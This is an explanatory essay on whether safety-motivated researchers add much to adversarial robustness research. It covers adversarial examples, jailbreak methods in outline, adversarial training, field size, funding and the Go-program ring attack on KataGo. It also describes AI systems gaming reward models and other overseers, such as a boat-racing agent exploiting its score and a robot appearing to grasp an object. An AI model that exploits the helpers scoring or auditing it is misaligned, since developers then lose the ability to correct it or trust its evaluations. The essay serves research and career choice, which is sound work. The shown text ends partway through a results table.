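# Whether safety-motivated researchers add much to adversarial robustness research

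## Adversarial robustness research and the idea of marginal value

Adversarial robustness research tries to make machine learning models behave correctly on inputs deliberately chosen to make them fail. Early work focused on spam filters and image classifiers, and much of the field has since moved to the large language models behind chatbots. Universities, technology companies and defence agencies have funded it for more than a decade. Some people choose their research by its likely effect on severe risks from AI, such as a model that helps someone build a biological weapon or a system that escapes its developers' control. They disagree about how much they can add to this field. Some conclude that it is already so well supplied that one more of them would add little. Others answer that the field has mostly studied the wrong attacks, and that few people work on the ones that could contribute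 to a catastrophe.

### Adversarial examples

An image classifier is a neural network that takes a picture's pixel values and returns a label. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still uses the stock example, a photograph of a panda that the network correctly labels "panda". The network learns to do this through training, which adjusts its internal weights using the gradient, a list of how much the network's error would rise or fall if each weight changed slightly. An attacker can apply the same calculation to the picture by holding the weights fixed and computing how the error would change if each pixel became a little brighter or darker. The attacker then shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that increases the error. The new picture looks like the old one to a person, but the network no longer labels it "panda".

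In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named these altered inputs "adversarial examples". They searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a network give it a label of their choosing. AlexNet classified every photograph in one altered set as an ostrich. Random noise did far less harm. A network still classified about half of the handwritten digits correctly when noise made them hardly readable to a person, but much smaller changes aimed at that network reduced its accuracy to zero. Other networks, including some trained on different data, also misclassified some of the altered images, so an attacker could prepare an attack on one model and try it on another.

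A year later Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, reduced the attack to a single step:

$$\eta = \epsilon \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the picture, $y$ its correct label, $\theta$ the network's weights and $J$ the error. The attacker shifts each pixel by a fixed amount $\epsilon$ in the direction given by the sign of the gradient at that pixel. A shift about the size of the smallest brightness step in an ordinary digital image was enough to change a label.

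Their explanation was that many tiny changes add up. Suppose one unit in a network multiplies each of 150,000 pixel values by a weight of size 0.01 and sums the results. If every pixel shifts by 0.007 in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum rises by 10.5. If the shifts have random signs, they mostly cancel, and the sum typically changes by about 0.03. This explains a good deal, but *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a paper on how language models have made robustness harder to study, says the field has still struggled to fully understand why the weakness exists.

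An adversarial change to an input doesn't have to be small. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) defines an adversarial example as any input that an attacker has deliberately designed to make a model err, whether or not it resembles an ordinary input. That definition includes disguised malware and cleverly worded requests to a chatbot.

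### Threat models

No system can withstand an attacker with unlimited powers, such as one who can rewrite a network's weights. A claim of robustness therefore needs a threat model, which states who attacks, what they know and may change, how much effort they can spend, and what counts as success. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) asks researchers to state the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities, and warns that without them a proposed defence is often either impossible or trivial to refute. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) adds computing effort to the list.

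| | Bounded change to an image | User trying to jailbreak a chatbot | Model in training against a reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who attacks | An imagined opponent, played by the researcher | A user | No person; the training process does the searching |
| Knowledge and permitted changes | Usually full access to the weights; each pixel may move by at most, say, 8 steps out of 255 | Often only the chatbot's replies; any text, at any length, over many turns | Usually only the scores; any output the model can produce |
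| Effort | A set number of gradient steps | Anything from a few minutes of typing to a long automated search | The whole training run |
| Success | A wrong label | Help that the developer meant the chatbot to refuse | A high score for an output that people would rate badly |

The image case limits the size of the change because a large change to a picture can change its correct label. If an attacker swaps a photograph of a cat for one of a dog and the network returns "dog", the network is right. The limit is a crude way to guarantee that the correct label stays the same, and few researchers think real attackers would respect it. Carlini and colleagues call this threat model highly limited, but defend it because it is precise and because a model that fails even here will almost certainly fail against more realistic attacks. However, a network that resists small pixel changes can still fail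 on a rotated picture.

A jailbreak is an input that makes a language model give help that its developer trained or configured it to refuse, such as instructions for making explosives. Limiting how much an attacker can change the input serves no purpose here, as Rando and colleagues point out, because the developer wants the instructions withheld however the request is worded. Attacks include role-play, a string of gibberish at the end of a prompt, and a prompt so long that it dilutes the safeguards. If the attacker can download the model, further training on harmful examples may also count as an attack.

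This freedom makes the problem harder to measure. No formula separates harmful answers from harmless ones, so testers commonly use another language model to judge them. That model can make mistakes, and an attacker may be able to fool it too. Gradients are also a poorer guide for attacks on text than on images, because a word can't be changed by a small amount as a pixel can. When Rando and colleagues wrote in 2025, skilled people were still finding more serious failures by hand than automated searches could.

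The last column of the table needs more explanation because it involves no attacker. Developers cannot pay a person to grade every answer that a language model produces during training. Instead they collect a sample of human judgements and train a second model, the reward model, to predict them. The reward model then scores the language model's outputs, and training makes high-scoring kinds of output more likely. If the reward model overrates long and confident answers, training will tend to make the language model's answers longer and more confident, whether or not they improve. Much as in the panda case, an optimiser is searching for inputs on which a learned model errs, but here the inputs are answers instead of images.

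Gilmer and colleagues describe adversarial robustness as one instance of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. Hendrycks (2021) applies this to training in *Unsolved ML safety problems*, arguing that a learned stand-in for human values must also hold up against an optimiser with an incentive to game it. His example is a program that learned to earn a high score in a boat-racing game by driving the wrong way, catching fire and ramming other boats. That score was built into the game rather than learned by a model, so the example shows a measure being gamed but is not direct evidence about reward models. Reward models are one kind of AI overseer, meaning any model that scores, checks or monitors another model.

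### Adversarial training and robust accuracy

The most direct defence is to attack a model while training it and to teach it the right answers on the attacks. Goodfellow and colleagues did this with their one-step method on handwritten digits, and the network's error rate on one-step attacks fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the idea in the form that the field has used since, a minimax problem. For a training set of $n$ pictures it reads:

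$$\min_{\theta}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\; \max_{\delta_i\in\mathcal{S}}\; L(\theta,\, x_i+\delta_i,\, y_i)$$

$L$ is the loss, a number that is large when the network does badly on a picture $x_i$ with correct label $y_i$. The set $\mathcal{S}$ contains every change $\delta_i$ that the threat model permits, and the sum divided by $n$ is an average over the pictures.

The inner step, the maximum, is the attack, which searches for the permitted change that increases the loss most while the weights $\theta$ are held fixed. Mądry and colleagues approximated it by repeatedly taking a small step along the sign of the gradient and moving the result back inside $\mathcal{S}$ if it had left. The outer step, the minimum, is the defence, which adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the attacked images. Changing the weights makes the old attacks out of date, so the inner search has to start again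 every round. Adversarial training therefore takes considerably more computation than ordinary training.

The usual measure of robustness is robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that a model still gets right under a specified attack. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Mądry and colleagues reached more than 89% against the strongest attacks they tried. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, they reached 46%. Others have improved on these 2017 figures, but Rando and colleagues still describe robustness to small bounded changes as largely unsolved.

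Finding the worst possible change to an input is usually too hard to do exactly, so a measured robust accuracy is an upper limit that a better attack may lower. Carlini and colleagues found that, for most published defences, other researchers soon showed that the original tests were wrong or incomplete.

The formula also shows where people with different concerns can diverge. $\mathcal{S}$ contains every change the threat model permits, and training guarantees nothing about changes outside it. For jailbreaks, $\mathcal{S}$ has no clear boundary and nobody can specify an agreed $L$, so developers who use adversarial training there mostly train against attacks they already know.

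### Average and marginal value

Whether another person should join the field depends on the marginal value of a researcher, which is the difference one more researcher makes. This can differ from the average value, which is what the whole field achieves divided by the number of people in it.

Suppose twelve friends are helping someone move out of a third-floor flat. Together they carry down 120 boxes an hour, an average of ten each. Because everything has to go down one narrow staircase, a thirteenth friend raises the total only to 121, so her marginal value is one box an hour. Carrying boxes is still the most important job of the day, but she would do far more good by fetching the keys to the new flat, since nobody has collected them and the letting agent closes at noon.

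People who advise against joining a large research field are usually making this kind of argument, and they can make it while thinking the field's work excellent. The common tool for it is a test with three parts. Importance is how much good it would do to solve the problem, neglectedness is how little effort the problem already receives, and tractability is how far extra effort would move it towards a solution. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours, in *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, uses the names scale, neglectedness and solvability, and adds personal fit. Defined carefully, the three parts multiply into marginal value:

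$$\frac{\text{good done}}{\text{extra person}} = \underbrace{\frac{\text{good done}}{\%\text{ of problem solved}}}_{\text{importance}} \times \underbrace{\frac{\%\text{ of problem solved}}{\%\text{ more effort}}}_{\text{tractability}} \times \underbrace{\frac{\%\text{ more effort}}{\text{extra person}}}_{\text{neglectedness}}$$

As a hypothetical example, a newcomer would add 0.1% to the effort of a field of 1,000 researchers, but 5% to that of a group of 20. For the two choices to be equally valuable, the larger field would have to be fifty times better on importance and tractability combined.

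Marginal value is simple to calculate, but the inputs are hard to determine. The test treats researchers as interchangeable, although one who brings a new method can add more than another who uses existing ones. The result also depends on how broadly the problem is defined. Many people work on adversarial robustness, but far fewer work on the robustness of reward models against the models they train. Which count to use depends on how much of the broader work also helps with the narrower problem, and the two camps disagree about that.

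### Who counts as safety-motivated

In this debate, a safety-motivated researcher is someone who chooses research mainly for its expected effect on severe risks from AI. A mainstream researcher works on robustness for scientific, commercial, security or defence reasons. It is hard for outsiders to tell the two apart because the difference lies in their reasons for choosing a project.

Nicholas Carlini is an example of a researcher who is hard to classify by motive. In 2017 he published attacks on neural networks at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading computer-security conference. He also co-wrote *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021), which defines its subject by an emphasis on long-term and long-tail risks, the latter being rare events with very large consequences. In their position paper, which lists him at the AI company Anthropic,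 Rando and colleagues warn that rare successful attacks become more serious as models grow more capable. A reader cannot tell from these publications how he would rank his own motives, but a head count of safety-motivated researchers would have to include or exclude him.

Researchers from different kinds of institutions also work together. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a set of standard definitions from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, has authors from that institute, a university, the network-equipment company Cisco, and the American and British government bodies for AI safety and security.

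The motives overlap too. Carlini and colleagues give three common reasons to study attacks: to stop real attackers, to measure how far machines fall short of human perception, and to learn how a system behaves in the worst case. To illustrate the last, they calculate that if a system fails once in a billion uses, a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of catching the fault, whereas a determined search might find it. An engineer responsible for self-driving cars and a person worried about catastrophe could both want that search and run it with the same code. If they also pick the same model and threat model, their results are equally useful to everyone else, whatever their motives. A safety-motivated researcher adds something distinctive only by choosing a different model or threat model.

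## The case that the field is already crowded

The argument against joining the field has four premises and a conclusion.

1. Many capable people already work on adversarial robustness.
2. Their funders have commercial, scientific or military reasons to pay for the work, and will go on paying whatever safety-motivated people do.
3. As a field grows, each new researcher adds less to it.
4. Some other problems matter about as much for severe risks, offer about as good a chance of progress, and have far fewer people working on them.
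5. Therefore a safety-motivated researcher does more good by working on one of those problems.

The conclusion doesn't follow without the fourth premise, which is easy to leave out. A crowded field could still be the best place to work if every less crowded one were either unimportant or hopeless.

### Ratings by safety researchers

In the fifth post of a series on "Pragmatic AI Safety", Hendrycks and Woodside (2022) rated research areas by how much they could reduce existential risk from AI. They gave each area one to three dots for importance, neglectedness and tractability. An area got more dots for neglectedness if fewer people worked on it. The table gives some of their ratings.

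| Research area | Importance | Neglectedness | Tractability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial robustness | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Power-averseness (models that avoid gaining more power than a task needs) | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Honest AI (models that assert only what they hold to be true) | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Anomaly detection (flagging unfamiliar and possibly dangerous events) | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Automated moral philosophy (models that do original work in ethics) | 3 | 3 | 1 |
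| Transparency (understanding how models work inside) | 3 | 1 | 1 |

Adversarial robustness is as important and tractable as power-averseness and honest AI, but less neglected. Hendrycks and Woodside wrote that many researchers worked on robustness, while a handful worked on power-averseness. They also noted that the most cited paper on anomaly detection had a little over 1,000 citations, while one paper on adversarial robustness had more than 10,000.

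The dots rank the areas but do not measure how far apart they are. Multiplying them gives 6 for adversarial robustness and 18 for power-averseness, a threefold advantage, but the gap between a handful of researchers and a large field could be far wider. Two areas with two dots each for tractability could also differ a great deal. Hendrycks and Woodside thought there was a good case for working on every area they listed, including adversarial robustness, and they named parts of it that few people study.

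*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI, describes adversarial robustness as "a relatively crowded area" and suggests that people be selective about their projects in it, with some exceptions. It also cites slow progress, and rates the field's tractability as uncertain but low to medium. FAR.AI preferred what it called fault-tolerant alignment, which means designing training and oversight so that they still work when some of the models involved can be fooled. It judged that approach highly neglected and plausibly tractable, though it wanted further work to confirm this.

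In an overview for students and researchers thinking of changing fields, Critch (2020) scored how neglected each area was in 2015 and 2020 and forecast its score for 2030. Out-of-distribution robustness went from 5 out of 10 to 3, with a forecast of 1. This research tries to keep a system working when conditions differ from those in training, as when a self-driving car first drives in snow. The scores support the case only by analogy, because adversarial robustness deals with opponents who search for a system's weaknesses.

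Critch expected the area to become less neglected because technology companies cannot sell AI products that break when conditions change. That incentive is weaker for deliberate attacks. A carmaker loses customers every winter if its system fails in snow, but it loses nothing from a system that misreads altered road signs until someone alters one. Crowding was also only part of Critch's reason for ranking the area low, since he gave it just 1 out of 10 for helpfulness to existential safety. He called his scores entirely subjective.

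### Counting the papers

Nicholas Carlini's running list of papers on adversarial examples is the best-known measure of the field's size. In a guide for newcomers last updated in November 2019, Carlini (2018) described the list as unfiltered and put it at more than 1,000 papers. It held 13,697 when updates stopped in September 2025, according to Waseda University's *New pages*. A Waseda research group has continued the list and had added 2,806 papers by 1 September 2026, or about eight a day, bringing the total to 16,503.

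The newer figure includes some papers from outside the field. The Waseda group trained a simple text classifier on Carlini's entries and lists every new paper that scores 40% or higher. In tests on papers not used in training, the classifier ranked a genuine entry above a non-entry more than 99% of the time. However, the threshold also admits papers that the classifier rates as more likely than not to fall outside the field. The list now covers most of machine learning security. Its entries for August 2026 include attacks on traffic-sign recognition, malware detectors and chatbots, but also work on poisoned training data and a way to hide which websites a person visits.

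The number of papers also differs from the number of researchers. If each paper took half a year of one person's full-time work, 2,800 papers a year would mean 1,400 full-time researchers, and a newcomer would add about 0.07% to the field's effort. If each paper took two years of full-time work, divided among its authors, there would be 5,600 full-time researchers, and a newcomer would add about 0.02%. Both figures are small enough for the first premise to hold.

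Toner and Acharya (2022) compared robustness research with other safety research in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*. They worked at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University that groups scientific papers into clusters based on which papers cite each other. Toner and Acharya searched for clusters containing AI safety terms, read samples from the most promising ones and kept eight, which contained 15,197 papers in total.

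| Area | Papers | Share of the eight clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | 6,154 | 40% |
| Interpretability | 5,004 | 33% |
| Reward learning | 4,039 | 27% |

One robustness cluster, almost exclusively about adversarial examples, held 4,406 papers, or 29% of the total. The robustness clusters had almost no papers before 2014 and grew quickly from about 2017. Toner and Acharya suggested that the topic's prestige may have left related problems relatively neglected.

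The search terms partly shaped this result. They included "adversarial example" and "adversarial learning" but left out "distributional shift", the usual term for changed conditions, because many other areas of machine learning use it. The resulting clusters are therefore better evidence that adversarial examples form a large and cohesive literature than of its exact share of safety research. The field looks small beside AI research as a whole, since the adversarial-example cluster made up about 0.2% of the over 1.9 million papers in the mostly-AI clusters on CSET's map. Someone who thinks the field is crowded can accept this figure, because a person choosing between safety problems needs to compare it with other safety problems.

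Broader counts don't help much with that comparison. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at CSET, estimated in *Still a drop in the bucket* that about 45,000 articles on AI safety appeared between 2018 and 2023, roughly 2% of AI research. The estimate used a deliberately wide definition of AI safety and gave no separate share for robustness. A year earlier, ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* listed data poisoning, algorithmic fairness and gender bias among the prominent research clusters. Applying Toner and Acharya's 40% to ETO's total would mix two different definitions of AI safety.

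A more recent count supports the opposite view. *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, used a language model to classify the titles and abstracts of all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three leading machine learning conferences. The model classed 2,328 of them as AI safety, counting only work on advanced models and on models that pursue the wrong goals. Of those, 298 (about 13%) were on adversarial robustness and another 286 were on red-teaming, which means attacking a system to find its faults before someone else does. Adversarial robustness was the largest safety topic from 2020 to 2022, but interpretability overtook it in 2023 and now has 657 papers.

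The gap between 298 papers and 16,503 likely exists because these conferences reject most submissions and because the post's definition of AI safety would probably exclude a paper on traffic signs. The second reason leads to the strongest objection to the first premise, that most researchers in the field study attacks with little bearing on severe risks, so the relevant part may be quite small.

### Who pays, and why

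The second premise concerns motives as much as amounts of money. In February 2019 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, held a briefing for possible bidders on a programme called Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD). DARPA (2019) said it wanted a new generation of defences against attacks on machine learning. In its summary of the programme, DARPA already described research on such attacks as a "rapidly proliferating field" in which attacks were gaining on defences.

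In December 2021 DARPA released a testbed, datasets and software tools from the programme so that outsiders could evaluate defences, citing risks to self-driving vehicles and critical infrastructure (DARPA, 2021). DOT&E, the Defense Department's office for testing weapons and equipment, listed the programme's aims as building a theory of machine learning systems that could identify their vulnerabilities and the properties that make them more robust (DOT&E, 2022). By March 2024 DARPA was passing the technology on to protect military AI systems (Harper, 2024).

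These reasons have nothing to do with a model escaping its developers' control. An army would still want its image recognition to work when an enemy paints a pattern on a tank, even if nobody had ever worried about catastrophic AI. This supports the second premise as far as motive goes.

The amounts of money are harder to establish. DARPA wrote in its funding announcement for GARD that it expected to make several awards for one part of the programme and a single award for the other, but this plan doesn't show what Congress appropriated or what researchers received. Intel later announced that it and the Georgia Institute of Technology would lead one of the teams in a "four-year, multimillion-dollar" effort, with Intel as the prime contractor. That describes an actual award, but "multimillion-dollar" could mean $4 million or $40 million. If a researcher costs $250,000 a year including overheads,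 that is enough to pay for anywhere from four to forty people over the four years.

GARD was one of several programmes. DARPA has since started another, SABER, on attacks against battlefield AI. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, has run TrojAI, which looks for hidden triggers that an attacker has planted in a model. The US National Science Foundation and the European Union also fund university research on the security of machine learning. This suggests that public funders' interest did not depend on one programme manager. But TrojAI covers tampering with a model before anyone uses it, which overlaps only partly with adversarial examples, so the combined budgets would overstate the field's funding.

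Companies have their own reasons to fund this research. For 2019 to 2024, ETO credits Microsoft with 326 articles on AI safety in the broad sense, IBM with 241 and the car-parts maker Bosch with 93. Developers of language models now pay for work on jailbreaks as well. FAR.AI expected commercial funding to grow enormously once large parts of the economy depended on AI that attackers could exploit. It thought spending on robustness could then match today's total spending on information security, or even rival a country's defence budget.

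The best objection to the second premise is that this money may come too late or go to the wrong attacks. In 2023 FAR.AI estimated a 20% chance that someone solves adversarial robustness before transformative AI (AI that changes the world on a vast scale), a 45% chance that someone solves it afterwards, and a 35% chance that no one ever does. By "solved" it meant only that attackers could not in practice exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe. These were subjective guesses, but if the solution comes afterwards, developers will train the first such systems using reward models and other AI overseers that can still be fooled. Funding that arrives only after large losses would not help with that. A researcher who wants robustness solved before transformative AI could therefore do useful work now on a problem that the market will later fund generously.

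### Whether someone else would do the work

If other people will do the work anyway, a newcomer makes little difference by doing it. Suppose a safety-motivated researcher applies for a funded post. Let $v$ be the value of the work she would do there and $p$ the probability that the employer would otherwise hire someone else. Let $r$ be the value of the work that this other candidate would do in the post, and $a$ the value of what that candidate does instead if she takes it. Then

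$$\text{difference she makes} = v - p\,(r - a)$$

Suppose $v = 10$, $r = 9$ and $p = 0.9$. If the other candidate leaves for work of no value to safety, so that $a = 0$, she makes a difference of only 1.9, although her work is worth 10. If the other candidate finds work worth 6, the difference rises to 7.3. She then has to compare this with the difference she would make in another job, calculated the same way.

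The value of $a$ depends on what happens to the candidate who is rejected in the newcomer's favor. That candidate may take a similar post elsewhere and displace somebody, who displaces somebody else, until the last person in the chain leaves the field. If posts are scarce and applicants plentiful, the total amount of robustness research stays about the same, and the newcomer mainly changes who does it. If posts are hard to fill, nobody leaves, and the newcomer adds nearly a whole person's work.

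The most direct evidence would be the number of qualified applicants for each post and how long posts stay empty. Publication figures are weaker evidence, but they suggest that willing people are not in short supply. In the LessWrong count, five of nine safety papers in 2019 had links to a list of safety organisations and funders, compared with 150 of 954 (16%) in 2026. The search missed perhaps a tenth of the affiliations, too few to change this pattern. Most of the growth in safety research at these conferences has therefore come from people outside the organisations that specialise in it. However, these figures cover all of AI safety, and robustness may differ.

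Most published defences soon fail when other researchers test them, as Carlini and colleagues found, so people who can propose a defence must be more common than people who can test one properly. An employer could fill a post within a week and still lose much of its value by hiring someone who can only propose defences. For an unusually good evaluator, $r$ might be 3 instead of 9. With $a = 0$ and the other numbers unchanged, the difference she makes rises from 1.9 to 7.3.

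The researcher's freedom to choose her problem also matters, perhaps more than her skill. A team hired to harden a vehicle detector is given its threat model, so $r$ is close to $v$ for an equally able replacement. A professor or an independently funded student can pick the threat model. An equally skilled replacement with mainstream interests might spend the same years on image classifiers, work that a safety-motivated person might value at almost nothing. The replaceability argument is therefore strong when the funder sets the problem but much weaker when the researcher does. Many academic posts let the researcher choose, so the large number of mainstream researchers is a weaker reason not to take one.

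There is also some evidence that safety-motivated people drew others into the field. Critch thought that robustness in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error from rewards, had become less neglected between 2015 and 2020 partly because AI safety had taken off. If so, mainstream researchers would have done less of this work without safety-motivated people.

### Growth as a goal

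Hendrycks, one of the people who gave the field a single dot for neglectedness, disagrees with the third premise, that each new researcher adds less. Writing in the Alignment Newsletter about *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, he argued that its problems need thousands of researchers and that over a third of the machine learning community should work on safety. He thought that making systems safe would require many small improvements in quick succession, which a few people worried about existential risk could not produce alone. He also expected a larger community to make safety methods cheaper and more widely used. He considered work on adversaries useful for both present and long-term safety, and warned that the community would not grow if it shunned people who do such work.

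The strongest objection to the premise is that a researcher's value doesn't lie only in her own results. If she publishes a test that draws fifty mainstream researchers to a more relevant threat model, she has added far more than one person's work. This may also be easier in a field that already has conferences, shared code and thousands of readers. By the LessWrong count, safety research made up 8.3% of the papers accepted at ICLR and ICML in 2026, up from 0.3% across the three conferences in 2019, but still well short of a third.

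The objection applies only to people who could lead or redirect the field. It gives hardly any reason to write one more paper on a standard benchmark. It also applies equally well to other safety problems, and a newcomer might find it easier to shape a field of twenty people than one of several thousand.

### Whether the alternatives are better

The conference figures give some support to the fourth premise. The 2,328 safety papers in the LessWrong count include 34 on scheming and deception and nine on control, which aims to stop a model from doing serious harm even if it is trying to. Both numbers understate the amount of work, because much safety research appears only in preprints, workshops, reports and blog posts. These topics still look much less crowded than adversarial robustness.

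The main objection to the premise is that a problem may have few researchers because it is too hard. Hendrycks and Woodside wrote that nobody was working on automated moral philosophy, but they gave it one dot for tractability. They gave power-averseness two dots, explaining that early gains were easy in an area almost nobody had touched. They also warned that work on power-averseness depends on a less developed part of machine learning.

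Neglected fields also become crowded. Hendrycks and Woodside expected honest AI to become less neglected soon because it was easy to interest other researchers in the idea. Critch scored the neglect of interpretability at 8 out of 10 for 2015 and 6 for 2020, and forecast 2 for 2030. Interpretability is already the largest topic in AI safety by the LessWrong count. Someone who moved from adversarial robustness to interpretability in 2020 because it was less crowded would have found it crowded within a few years.

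## The case that safety researchers study neglected attacks

People who still want safety-motivated researchers in the field mostly accept that it is large. They reply that "adversarial robustness" covers many different problems, that crowding in one is little evidence of crowding in the others, and that newcomers can avoid the crowded ones. According to *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, most robustness work up to 2023 dealt with image classifiers and small, bounded changes to pixels.

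### The neglected parts of a crowded field

Even Hendrycks and Woodside, who rated the field as crowded and gave it one dot out of three for neglectedness, thought parts of it were understudied. They wrote that academics rarely studied large-scale systems because they lacked the computing power. They also thought too few people worked on attacks whose type the defender doesn't know in advance, or on attackers with large budgets. They described a neighbouring problem, keeping a model's stated confidence accurate while someone is trying to fool it, as highly neglected.

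FAR.AI gave a similar list that included unrestricted attacks, in which the attacker may change an input in any way, and attacks on systems that resemble future advanced AI, such as large language models and superhuman game-playing programs. It also included adversarial training with a limited aim, such as guaranteeing that a model will never cause a catastrophe even if an attacker can still provoke lesser mistakes.

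These judgements date from 2022 and 2023. The point about large systems has since become somewhat weaker, because the companies that own them now pay for work on jailbreaks.

### Models that train or check other models

FAR.AI studies these attacks mainly because they are relevant to the methods that developers use, or hope to use, to make advanced AI behave as intended. Most of these methods need a second model to train or check the one that will act in the world. FAR.AI calls the second model the helper and the model that will act in the world the main system. A helper may be, for example, a reward model or a tool that inspects the main system for hidden faults.

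If a reward model overrates long and confident answers, for instance, training teaches the main system to produce them, even though nobody attacked either model and the main system had no plan to cheat. This can also happen when a person gives the feedback. FAR.AI mentions a system that learned in training to appear to grasp an object without doing so.

The argument depends on helpers having such faults. FAR.AI's best guess was that a moderately resourced attacker could exploit every current machine learning system that does a non-trivial task, and it knew of none that had withstood a well-resourced attack. Developers can keep out human attackers by training on computers with no network connection, but they can't separate the main system from a helper that has to score it.

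FAR.AI rated five approaches by the main system's ability and incentive to exploit the helper. Ability depends on the computing power available for the attack and how much information the main system has about the helper. Incentive is highest when the main system is trained to increase the helper's score.

| Approach | Ability to exploit the helper | Incentive to exploit it | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
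| Reinforcement learning from a reward model | Medium | High | High |
| Scalable oversight | Medium | High | High |
| Imitation learning | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Imitative iterated distillation and amplification | High | Low | Medium |
| Auditing tools | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

People can correct a reward model during training, but training may expose new faults faster than people can fix them. Scalable oversight is a family of methods in which AI helps people judge work they could not judge alone, for instance by having two models argue opposite sides of a question. It protects against outputs that would fool a person working alone, unless those outputs also fool the AI helper.

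Imitation learning trains the main system to copy human demonstrations, which leaves no score to inflate but keeps the system at roughly human level. Iterated distillation and amplification tries to exceed that level. A model trained by imitation splits a hard question into parts, gives them to copies of itself and combines their answers. Developers then train a new model to produce the combined answers directly. The model does better by avoiding sub-questions on which its copies would fail, so it has little incentive to attack them. Its ability to attack them is high, because it may have detailed information about its own weaknesses and one bad answer could spread through the whole tree of questions.

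Auditing tools don't train the main system, but their results can still influence its training. A developer who has spent heavily on a model is unlikely to discard it after one failed test, and more likely to adjust the training and try again. Suppose an audit wrongly passes a dangerous model 10% of the time, and the developer tests up to ten versions. If every version is dangerous and the audit's errors are independent, the chance that one passes is $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or about 65%.

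The ratings are FAR.AI's subjective judgements. They are good reason to think that weak helpers matter, but they don't show that a helper must be right about everything. In FAR.AI's example, a self-driving car's reward model gives +1 for reaching the destination and −10 for crashing, but mistakenly gives +3 for repeatedly circling the block when someone has put certain stickers on road signs. The stickers would waste the passengers' time, but the car would still avoid crashing. A helper that reliably recognised catastrophes could prevent the worst outcomes, and may be easier to build than one that gets every score right.

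### The attack on KataGo

The best-known experiment from this side of the debate used the board game Go, in which two players place stones on a grid and capture groups of stones by surrounding them. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. They chose it because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit. It was far stronger than any human player, had learned by playing against itself, and searched possible continuations before each move. If even KataGo had a serious weakness, many other systems probably did too.

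The attacking program, or adversary, could only place stones or pass, like any player. It could run KataGo's network on any position to predict the reply, but it had no direct access to the weights.

The adversary started as an untrained network and played against a frozen copy of KataGo. It learned only from its own moves, because the aim was to beat KataGo rather than copy it. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's moves. An untrained network almost always loses to a strong opponent, so Wang and colleagues started it against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved it to stronger ones as it began to win.

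The first adversary exploited a scoring technicality. KataGo passed too early, the adversary passed in turn, and the game ended with the adversary ahead under the scoring rules KataGo had trained on. The adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. A simple rule against premature passing stopped the attack completely.

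Wang and colleagues then trained a second adversary against the patched program. It gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often until one move before the capture. Training this adversary took just under 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. The adversary won 97% of games against a version of KataGo that examined about 4,096 positions per move, which is already much stronger than the best human players.

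More search helped KataGo, but the adversary still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo examined ten million positions per move. That much search takes over an hour per move on high-end home hardware.

The adversary is a poor Go player and loses to human amateurs, so it must be winning by exploiting a specific flaw in KataGo. The same flaw exists in other programs. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. Kellin Pelrine, a co-author and Go expert, learned its strategy by studying its games. Playing without computer help, he won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

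People had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues knew, nobody had exploited these weaknesses before. But safety-motivated researchers weren't the only ones looking for such weaknesses. At about the same time, Timbers and colleagues, whose work FAR.AI attributes to DeepMind, attacked a private copy of the game-playing program AlphaZero. They won 90% of games when it played without search and 65% when it examined 800 positions per move. So someone would probably have shown that superhuman Go programs are exploitable even without FAR.AI, though perhaps not by finding the ring attack.

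The KataGo team had members from FAR.AI, MIT, UC Berkeley, McGill University and the Canadian institute Mila. Wang acknowledged funding from the Eric and Wendy Schmidt Center at the Broad Institute, a biomedical research centre.

### Three attempts to defend Go programs

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of the program's practice games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. The original adversary's win rate fell steadily, and it eventually won none of 50 games against a version that used only a little search. After more training against the new versions, the adversary won 47% of games against KataGo searching 4,096 positions per move.

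In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of this defence, along with two other defences. They trained new adversaries against each defended program, because a defence that stops only earlier attacks is of little use. *Beyond the Board*, FAR.AI's own account of the work, adds a result for one adversary against KataGo with more search.

| Defended program | New adversary | Positions examined per move | Adversary's wins |
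|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
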